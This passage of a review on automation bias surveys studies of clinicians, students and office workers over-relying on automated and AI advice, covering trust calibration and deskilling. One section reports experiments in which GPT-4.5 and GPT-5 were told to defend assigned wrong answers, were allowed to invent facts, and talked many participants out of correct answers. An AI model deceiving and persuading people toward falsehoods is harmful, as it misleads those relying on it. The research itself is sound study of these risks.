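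Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that complacency is too simple an explanation for results like this. In their research, the effect could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software. One possible cause is false marks, which take time away from readers' own search, much as flagged conflicts did for air traffic controllers. In that case, the software can make readers miss cancers even when they haven't followed its advice.

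Another possibility is that readers require stronger evidence to call a patient back when they have the software. A reader working alone might call a patient back because of a moderately suspicious area. With the software, the same reader notices the area, waits to see whether the software marks it, and takes a missing mark as a sign that the area is harmless, so the patient is not called back.

That can be a reasonable inference. As an invented example, suppose a suspicious area has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless areas. If no mark appears, the chance of cancer is

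(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%

A reader who becomes less suspicious is using real information. The mistake would be to overestimate how many cancers the software marks, or to forget that it may be worst at the subtle cancers the reader also finds difficult. Each missed cancer is still an omission error, even if the reader's inference was sound.

Earlier studies had found that the software helped or made no difference on average, but Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases.

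Explicit wrong suggestions can also have a large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

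Experience helped, but more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These comparisons do not show how the radiologists would have done alone, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping them and part from wrong ones misleading them.

### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

Lyell and colleagues measured both effects by including cases with no advice. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients using a simulated computer system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for them. In some cases the system gave no alerts, in others it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine, and in the rest it warned about a safe one instead.

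| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students were poor at finding the dangerous prescription on their own, and correct alerts helped them a lot. Wrong alerts made them do worse on both measures than they did with no alerts. Correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 cases, and wrong alerts added about 86. If both kinds of error matter equally, a system like this does more good than harm as long as fewer than about a third of cases have wrong alerts. If only missed dangerous prescriptions matter, the limit is almost 60%.

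Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in a drug reference, which they could open directly from every alert. The students also had no task other than prescribing, so automation bias can occur without the divided attention of the flight simulations.

Interrupting the students, or giving them longer patient histories and more medicines to consider, did not significantly change either kind of error. This does not fit the effort explanation well, since longer cases take more work to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to verify. The two findings may be compatible if many students never opened the reference, since the length of the check would then have had little effect on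 them.

The same review describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved diagnostic decisions, while wrong support made the decisions less accurate than they were without help. Pilots given wrong advice about ice on their aircraft also did worse than pilots given no advice.

Wrong readings also mislead clinicians in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

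*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which such errors did little harm overall, because the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its wrong answer in 12 readings, which is 10% of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all readings. This count excludes wrong answers that pathologists would also have given without the AI.

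### A trial with physicians and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from errors in a chatbot's advice. They describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had each completed 20 hours of training on what AI language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

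Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Physicians could ignore the recommendations and use conventional medical resources instead. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

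Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | –14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | –18.3 points |

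The adjusted differences are larger than simple subtraction would give because they come from the researchers' statistical model. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the group with planted errors would have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Its scores also varied more (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as one would expect if physicians caught some errors and missed others.

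Physicians in the trial could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The researchers planted the errors, so the result depends little on how good GPT-4o was. A newer model would make different mistakes, which physicians might find easier or harder to catch.

### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial does not establish automation bias, because any inaccurate information could have the same effect. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also do worse than one who reads the right diagnosis. The trial's registration record, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists its aim as measuring automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o. But both groups received AI advice, so the trial could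 not separate the effect of the error from the effect of its source.

To separate them, researchers would need physicians who receive the same recommendations, word for word, but believe that they come from a human expert. Some of these physicians would get the unaltered version and some the version with errors. The part of the harm that is specific to AI would then be

(AI, unaltered – AI, with errors) – (human, unaltered – human, with errors)

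Suppose the two AI groups score 85 and 73, a difference of 12 points. If the two human-advice groups score 85 and 79, wrong advice lowers scores by 6 points when it seems to come from a person, and the other 6 points are due to its seeming to come from an AI. If the human-advice groups also score 85 and 73, the source makes no difference. Wrong advice could even lower scores less when it seems to come from an AI, if physicians defer more to a senior colleague than to a chatbot.

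Adding a group that received no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none. If that group scored 78, the flawed advice would have lowered scores by 5 points and the unaltered advice would have raised them by 7. This would help a hospital decide whether to provide a chatbot, but it would not address the point raised by Zwaan and colleagues.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Physicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever the label. This supports the view that wrong advice can mislead people whether or not they think it came from an AI, at least for short written advice about medical images. A conversation with a chatbot may be different,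 because the physician can ask questions and the chatbot can defend its answer.

The content of advice can also persuade people, regardless of who or what gives it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if they judged that no cited source supported the AI, but only 35% of the time if they judged that at least one did. A citation in a colleague's note might have the same effect. However, physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources, so the direction of cause is uncertain.

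The objection applies less easily to omission errors. Students in Skitka's flight simulation missed events because no announcement came, and no false statement misled them. A human assistant who usually called out the events might have made them equally inattentive, but no group in the experiment had one.

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient whatever its source, so the trial's result is serious however the dispute is resolved, but the answer affects what might prevent the harm. If physicians give advice extra weight because it comes from an AI, correcting their beliefs about AI should help. If any plausible wrong suggestion would have misled them, they need a reason to examine the particular recommendation in front of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested an approach closer to the second.

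## How trust and skill change with continued use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year learns something about how often it fails, and may also get out of practice at doing the work without it. Trust affects how often that person checks the assistant's work, and skill affects whether they find the errors when they do.

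### Matching trust to accuracy

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

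A worker's trust can match an assistant's average accuracy and still be misplaced on some subjects. The "99% accurate" assistant in the earlier example made most of its errors on one unfamiliar subject. A worker using it needs what Lee and See call specificity, which means basing trust on the particular function or moment rather than on the system as a whole.

They describe three ways people come to trust a system. The first is analysis. For example, an analyst checks 40 figures, finds two wrong and judges how reliable the rest are. People can also reason by analogy, putting the system in a category they already trust. Most of us trust an unfamiliar engineer because we trust the profession's training and regulation, and an office worker may trust an assistant because the IT department approved it. Reputation works similarly. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to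 warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this.

The third route is feeling, the emotional response when a system meets or violates expectations. Lee and See argue that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling, partly because fully analyzing a complex system takes more effort than people can give. Only the analytic route requires a record of the system's accuracy, so a new user can trust an assistant a great deal before checking any of its answers. In one experiment, operators started with high trust after reading a description of what the automation was for.

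Whether people hand over a task also depends on how much they trust themselves. Lee and Moray studied this in the 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own ability, and to run the plant by hand when they trusted themselves more.

Either judgement can be wrong. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did. Drivers lost more trust in a faulty navigation aid when they knew the city. If the same applies to conversational assistants, workers will defer most on unfamiliar subjects, where they are also least able to recognise an error.

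### After a failure

High initial trust can be fragile, since people who expect an aid to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. In Lee and Moray's plant, trust fell after a fault and then recovered gradually. The largest effect came immediately and the remainder faded roughly exponentially, which corresponds to

remaining loss of trust = initial loss × (1 – r)ⁿ

where r is the share of the loss that a person recovers in each period and n is the number of periods. As an invented example, suppose a serious error lowers a worker's trust from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale, and each day without another error makes up a fifth of the remaining loss. Trust is back to about 70 after five days and 77 after ten. If the worker checks more while trust is low, most of that extra care is gone within two weeks, although the assistant is no more accurate than before.

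Trust recovered only partly in the plant, perhaps because operators who switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation was doing. Persistent faults kept lowering trust until operators understood them and learned to work around them. Both the size and the predictability of a fault affected trust, and a small fault with unpredictable results did more damage than a large, constant one.

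An assistant's errors are mostly unpredictable, so they should damage trust badly when workers notice them, but an unnoticed error looks like a success. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor a trusted system less often, and their trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults.

Some researchers expect a "first-failure effect", in which the first failure a person sees changes their trust far more than later ones do. The evidence is mixed. The sharp initial drop in trust in the plant fits the idea, as does the disappointment of people who expected perfection. But in another study that Lee and See cite, trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved. A good early record seems to have protected the system's reputation, which a large first-failure effect would have ruined.

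### When reliability changes during use

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge which of two colours was more common in an image, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust declined in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

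Two later experiments, with 80 participants each, used nearly the same task and the same changes in accuracy. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people for an answer both before and after the advice. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told people the right answer after every trial.

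| | Aid's accuracy | Feedback | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 100% to 50% | No | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 50% to 100% | No | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 70% to 100% | No | Rose |
| Holland and colleagues | Rising or falling | No | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | Rising or falling | Yes | No significant change, but higher throughout if the aid started out accurate |

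Without feedback, participants who disagreed with the aid could not be sure which of them was wrong, because the two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. That could explain why trust stayed flat in the 2024 experiment, but it doesn't explain the 2025 result. In the 2025 experiment, the declining group saw an aid get 50 answers in a row right and then make more and more errors until it was no better than chance, yet their average trust did not fall significantly. This is hard to reconcile with a large first-failure effect, although averages over 50 trials could hide a brief drop. It also shows that feedback is not always enough for people to calibrate their trust, even though chatbot users in an experiment described later did so only when they received it.

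People distinguish between good and bad aids when they have no earlier experience with them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with a more reliable aid gave it an average trust rating of 3.14, while others with a less reliable one gave theirs 2.30. People seem to have more difficulty revising a first impression. A worker who first uses an assistant for easy questions may therefore trust it just as much on a subject where it often fails.

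### Stated trust and actual checking

Holland and colleagues also recorded whether participants switched their answers when the aid disagreed with their first one. Switching tended to increase in the group whose aid improved and to decrease in the group whose aid got worse. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant by itself. Stated trust did not change in either group.

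As an aid improves, people may switch to its answer more often when it disagrees with them, even if their general opinion of it stays the same. People are probably less sure of their answers when those answers are wrong, and so more willing to switch. As the aid gets better, a larger share of its disagreements are with wrong answers.

Holland and Neyedli did not measure switching, but they suspected complacency because people's performance followed the aid's accuracy up and down. That pattern is weak evidence of complacency. In a task with two possible answers, suppose a person is right at a rate p when working alone, the aid is right at a rate a, and the person switches in a constant share s of disagreements. Then

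final accuracy = p + s × (a – p)

A person who is right 60% of the time alone, and who switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, will be right 75% of the time with a 90% accurate aid and 60% of the time with a 60% accurate one. The person's accuracy changes with the aid's even though they switch equally often with both aids.

Other studies also find a loose connection between trust and checking. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Perhaps trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites other work in which trust did not predict whether people detected failures. But trust is still relevant, because the loop described above depends on evidence that people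 monitor trusted systems less.

Trust and reliance are only loosely connected, partly because time pressure and managers' rules also affect whether people check. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a harder task can make people rely on an aid more because they doubt themselves, but trust it less because it makes more errors.

According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most earlier studies measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. That rating may differ from how much the person trusted the system when deciding whether to check its work.

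### Physicians whose results contradicted an AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from experience that an AI was wrong. Its two online experiments included 105 and 118 physicians. (These 223 physicians are not the 223 health professionals in the simulation mentioned earlier.) Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Labels, supposedly from an AI, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. In reality, the drug worked equally well in both groups.

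Physicians decided whether to give each patient a drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
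|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians made the labels look right by following them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

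In the second experiment the two groups recovered equally often, so this explanation does not work. Physicians may instead have remembered recoveries that followed treatment. They would have seen about 16 of those among the "highly sensitive" patients and 8 among the others, again because of how often they gave each group the drug.

Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI itself, and only once, at the end. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more than those who rated it lower, so stated trust again failed to predict behaviour.

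The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what the task showed them, so following the label at first was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that such deference may be sensible in a profession that relies on established protocols. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the ratings, because each physician had seen 60 results before giving a rating. Describing the labels as AI-based may also have had little effect, since members of the public made the same mistake in an earlier version of the task without that description.

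Each physician did the task in a single session, and the experiments on changing reliability covered 300 quick decisions. Claims about how trust develops over months of work are therefore mostly extrapolations from short experiments. In one field study, operators adapting to computerised equipment based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding and finally on faith. Pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. But neither finding shows whether the same person catches fewer errors after a year.

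### Losing practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out another long-term problem. Operators of an automated system must monitor it and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned to run it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. One response is to have people practise handling failures in a simulator.

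An analyst who has written many briefs without AI may notice that a revenue figure doesn't fit the growth rate beside it. Someone who has only edited an assistant's drafts has had fewer chances to learn what a wrong figure looks like. *Ontological deskilling* describes the same concern in medicine, where trainees who delegate tasks to AI lose chances to practice them and have their mistakes corrected.

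### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor who can't find an adenoma without the software won't notice when the software misses it, so the doctor's own skill affects how many of the software's errors get caught.

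*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. After the introduction, the AI was switched on for some days and off for others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

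However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, soon after the centres introduced the AI in late November and December 2021. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, but Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

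Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI, which adds to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors' unaided performance had already declined. But a change in the patients would also lower the later detection rates, both with and without AI.

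Even if the decline is real, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark growths rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, and an earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors shift attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating.

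Two longer studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

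The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may be temporary.

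A study in Japan counts somewhat against that explanation. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), compared examinations with and without AI at one centre over three years. Doctors had AI in only half of the examination rooms, and their detection rate without it did not decline. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Ordinary improvement over the three years could again have masked a loss of skill.

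The Polish and Norwegian studies may disagree partly because the Polish one counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one ignored polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any decline may have been mostly in less serious growths. Advanced adenomas were rare, though, so the study could easily have missed a small change.

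### Office workers and programmers

Evidence about skill in office work is thinner, and some of it is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more, much as Lee and Moray's findings would suggest. The survey did not test ability, so people who reported thinking less about a task may have lost skill or may simply have stopped spending effort where it wasn't needed.

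Shen and Tamkin did test ability in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which programmers need to find errors in an assistant's code. Because the study was one short session with new material, it measured failure to learn rather than loss of existing skill. The developers were therefore more like Bainbridge's second generation of operators than the experienced doctors in Poland.

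## What changes when the advice comes as a conversation

In most of the experiments described so far, people could read the advice but not reply to it. A conversational assistant also answers questions about its advice. This could help workers catch errors, because a good question can expose a weak answer, but it also gives the assistant more chances to make a wrong answer convincing.

### What dialogue adds

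Suppose the analyst with the wrong revenue number is working in a chat window. The assistant presents the number in the same fluent prose as before, but now the analyst can ask where it came from and get a reason, object that it looks low and get a reply, or ask the assistant to check its own work.

A printed report can also contain fluent prose and reasons. Only the reply to an objection and the self-check require an exchange. To isolate the effect of conversation, an experiment would have to keep the prose and reasons the same and vary only whether the reader can reply.

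An assistant's polished prose may by itself make errors much harder to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake a polished style for reliability, even though language models produce invented facts as fluently and confidently as real ones. An assistant that can discuss almost any subject may also seem equally competent at all of them. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that people expect a conversation partner to try to be truthful and may carry that expectation over to a machine.

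### Four experiments with a persuasive adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

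In the first three experiments, the participants were US psychology students and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them not to look anything up, so participants had only their own knowledge and the adviser's arguments to go on.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a good, mixed or bad record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about.

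| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 95% | 90% |
| Right twice | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |

Some of these people would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 – c) / 2, where c is the person's initial confidence. Average confidence in the first experiment was 21%, which gives a chance of about 40%.

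Participants relied heavily on the adviser from the start, and only feedback about its errors reduced that reliance. Even with feedback, most still followed the adviser after seeing it fail four times in a row. Participants without feedback rated the adviser with the good record as wrong less often than the others, but an adviser's record did not affect how often they followed it.

The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants had a conversation, and the others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The researchers also randomly assigned feedback and left out the mixed record. Of the participants who had a conversation, 42% were persuaded, compared with 17% of those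 who saw the hint.

| | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, good record | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, bad record | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, good record | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, bad record | 48% | 16% |

Feedback again made participants more willing to follow an adviser with a good record than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. A good record also made participants more willing to follow the hint, so they may simply have learned how often the source was right, without forming any special trust through conversation.

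The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. The 263 people who received advice were US adults from an online panel, and all got feedback. Across all five questions, including those on which the adviser agreed with them, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates work out to about 71% and 48%.

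AI advisers already succeeded more often than human advisers at the first disagreement (83% against 50%), before either had a track record. On the fifth question, AI advisers with a perfect record succeeded 90% of the time and those with a mixed record 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the hint left out

The third experiment shows that a persuasive AI can talk people out of correct answers they were almost certain of. It is weaker evidence about the effect of dialogue itself, because the hint gave no reasons, and someone who is 95% confident has little cause to give up an answer just because it is contradicted. The conversation added both arguments and the chance to reply, and the results don't show which of them mattered.

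The instructions also differed. Participants given the hint read that it came from "an experimental AI assistant", while those in the conversations read that they would talk to "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made the hint seem less reliable.

The fourth experiment suggests that the arguments mattered a great deal. Human and AI advisers exchanged about the same number of chat messages with participants, but the AI was far more persuasive. Its typical message was about four times as long as a human adviser's, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Participants' beliefs about whether their adviser was a human or an AI probably explain little of the gap. About half of the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they switched about as often as those who thought it was human.

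Conversation length had no clear relation to persuasion in the third and fourth experiments, and in the second, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive. This might suggest that the exchange itself didn't persuade people, but the evidence is weak because people who are quickly convinced also stop talking sooner.

The instruction to persuade makes it harder to apply these results to office work. An ordinary assistant that gives a wrong revenue number hasn't been told to defend it and may withdraw it when the analyst objects. But Jones and colleagues point out that an adviser might be more persuasive when it makes an honest error than when it has to argue for an answer somebody else chose. The results are also harder to apply because participants had no money at stake.

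### When the adviser is right

Conversation also made people more willing to accept correct advice. In the third experiment, the adviser disagreed with participants on two of the first four questions. The next table shows how often participants who received no feedback switched to the adviser's answer.

| | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right | 81% | 25% |
| Adviser was wrong | 48% | 32% |

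People who saw hints rejected 68% of the wrong advice, and those who had conversations rejected 52%. But people were more than three times as likely to accept right advice when it came in a conversation. If half of the advice is wrong, people end up with the right answer about 67% of the time after a conversation and 47% of the time after a hint. An employer who looked only at final accuracy would prefer the conversation, even though people caught fewer errors that way.

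Conversation may have favoured the truth because some false positions are hard to defend at length. But the advantage is fragile. On the first question of that experiment, the rates after a conversation were 65% for right advice and 59% for wrong advice, too close to tell apart.

Jones and colleagues then combined all four experiments, using only questions where the adviser's record could not affect the comparison. When participants were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. Workers often consult an assistant about things they don't know, and in those cases correct advice is little or no more persuasive than wrong advice. Strong confidence is also a poor guide to who should resist the advice, since 45% of the answers that participants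 gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### The same words in different formats

In two experiments with 1,222 people in total, Anderl and colleagues presented the same short texts on general knowledge as an encyclopedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing out its answer, or a recording of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Half of each person's texts were accurate. The others contained errors or contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how credible each text was.

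Participants distinguished accurate from inaccurate texts better on the encyclopedia page than when listening to Alexa. The comparison between the page and typed chat is more relevant here. That difference was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.21) but was in the second (p = 0.03). Removing the brand names did not change the results.

Typed chat may therefore make errors somewhat harder to recognise even when the words are identical. But the apparent source changed along with the format, because even the unbranded versions looked like an encyclopedia or a chatbot. Participants also watched the chat without being able to ask questions. Anderl and colleagues expect a stronger effect in a real exchange, which is plausible, but participants could then also have asked about the wolf.

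*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a clearer difference with pictures of text. The researchers showed 405 people in Poland four health claims, two true and two false, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One of the false claims was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

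| | Article | ChatGPT conversation | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False claims | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible the true claims seemed, but false claims seemed more credible in the ChatGPT conversation than in the article, and most credible in the forum post. So the effect is not specific to AI, and it may not be specific to conversation either, because the forum poster's username suggested health expertise and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. People who used AI models more often were no better at doubting the false claims in the ChatGPT format.

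Both studies measured ratings, so they can't show how often people miss errors. Someone who rates a false claim 2.56 out of 5 still leans towards disbelief and might never act on it.

### AI answers and ordinary search

A chat answer often replaces a list of search results, so the reader sees different evidence. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants had a search engine, and the others had an AI tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

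On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the tool tended to understate the cargo space of one of the cars. On that pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

The AI group was worse at catching errors than the 47% suggests. Of the 51 people with the tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 chose correctly because the tool gave them a right answer, in some cases after they put the question in their own words. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

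Dialogue can't explain any of this, because Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately built the tool to treat each query separately and reject questions that referred to earlier ones. The comparison with search also doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. People using the search engine could open pages that listed the correct measurements, so many of them may never have seen the error. The comparison does show that a wrong answer in prose can mislead everyone who receives it, even without argument or follow-up.

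People could still have sent another query, but that option does little good when nothing in the answer prompts them to use it. In a second experiment with a similar tool, 19 participants who saw plain answers asked for the whole comparison in one query for each of two pairs of cars. They all got a right answer for one pair and a wrong answer for the other. Only two asked a meaningful follow-up question after the right answer, and only two did after the wrong one, even though the wrong answer gave an oddly small cargo space for a large car.

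### What people clicked and copied

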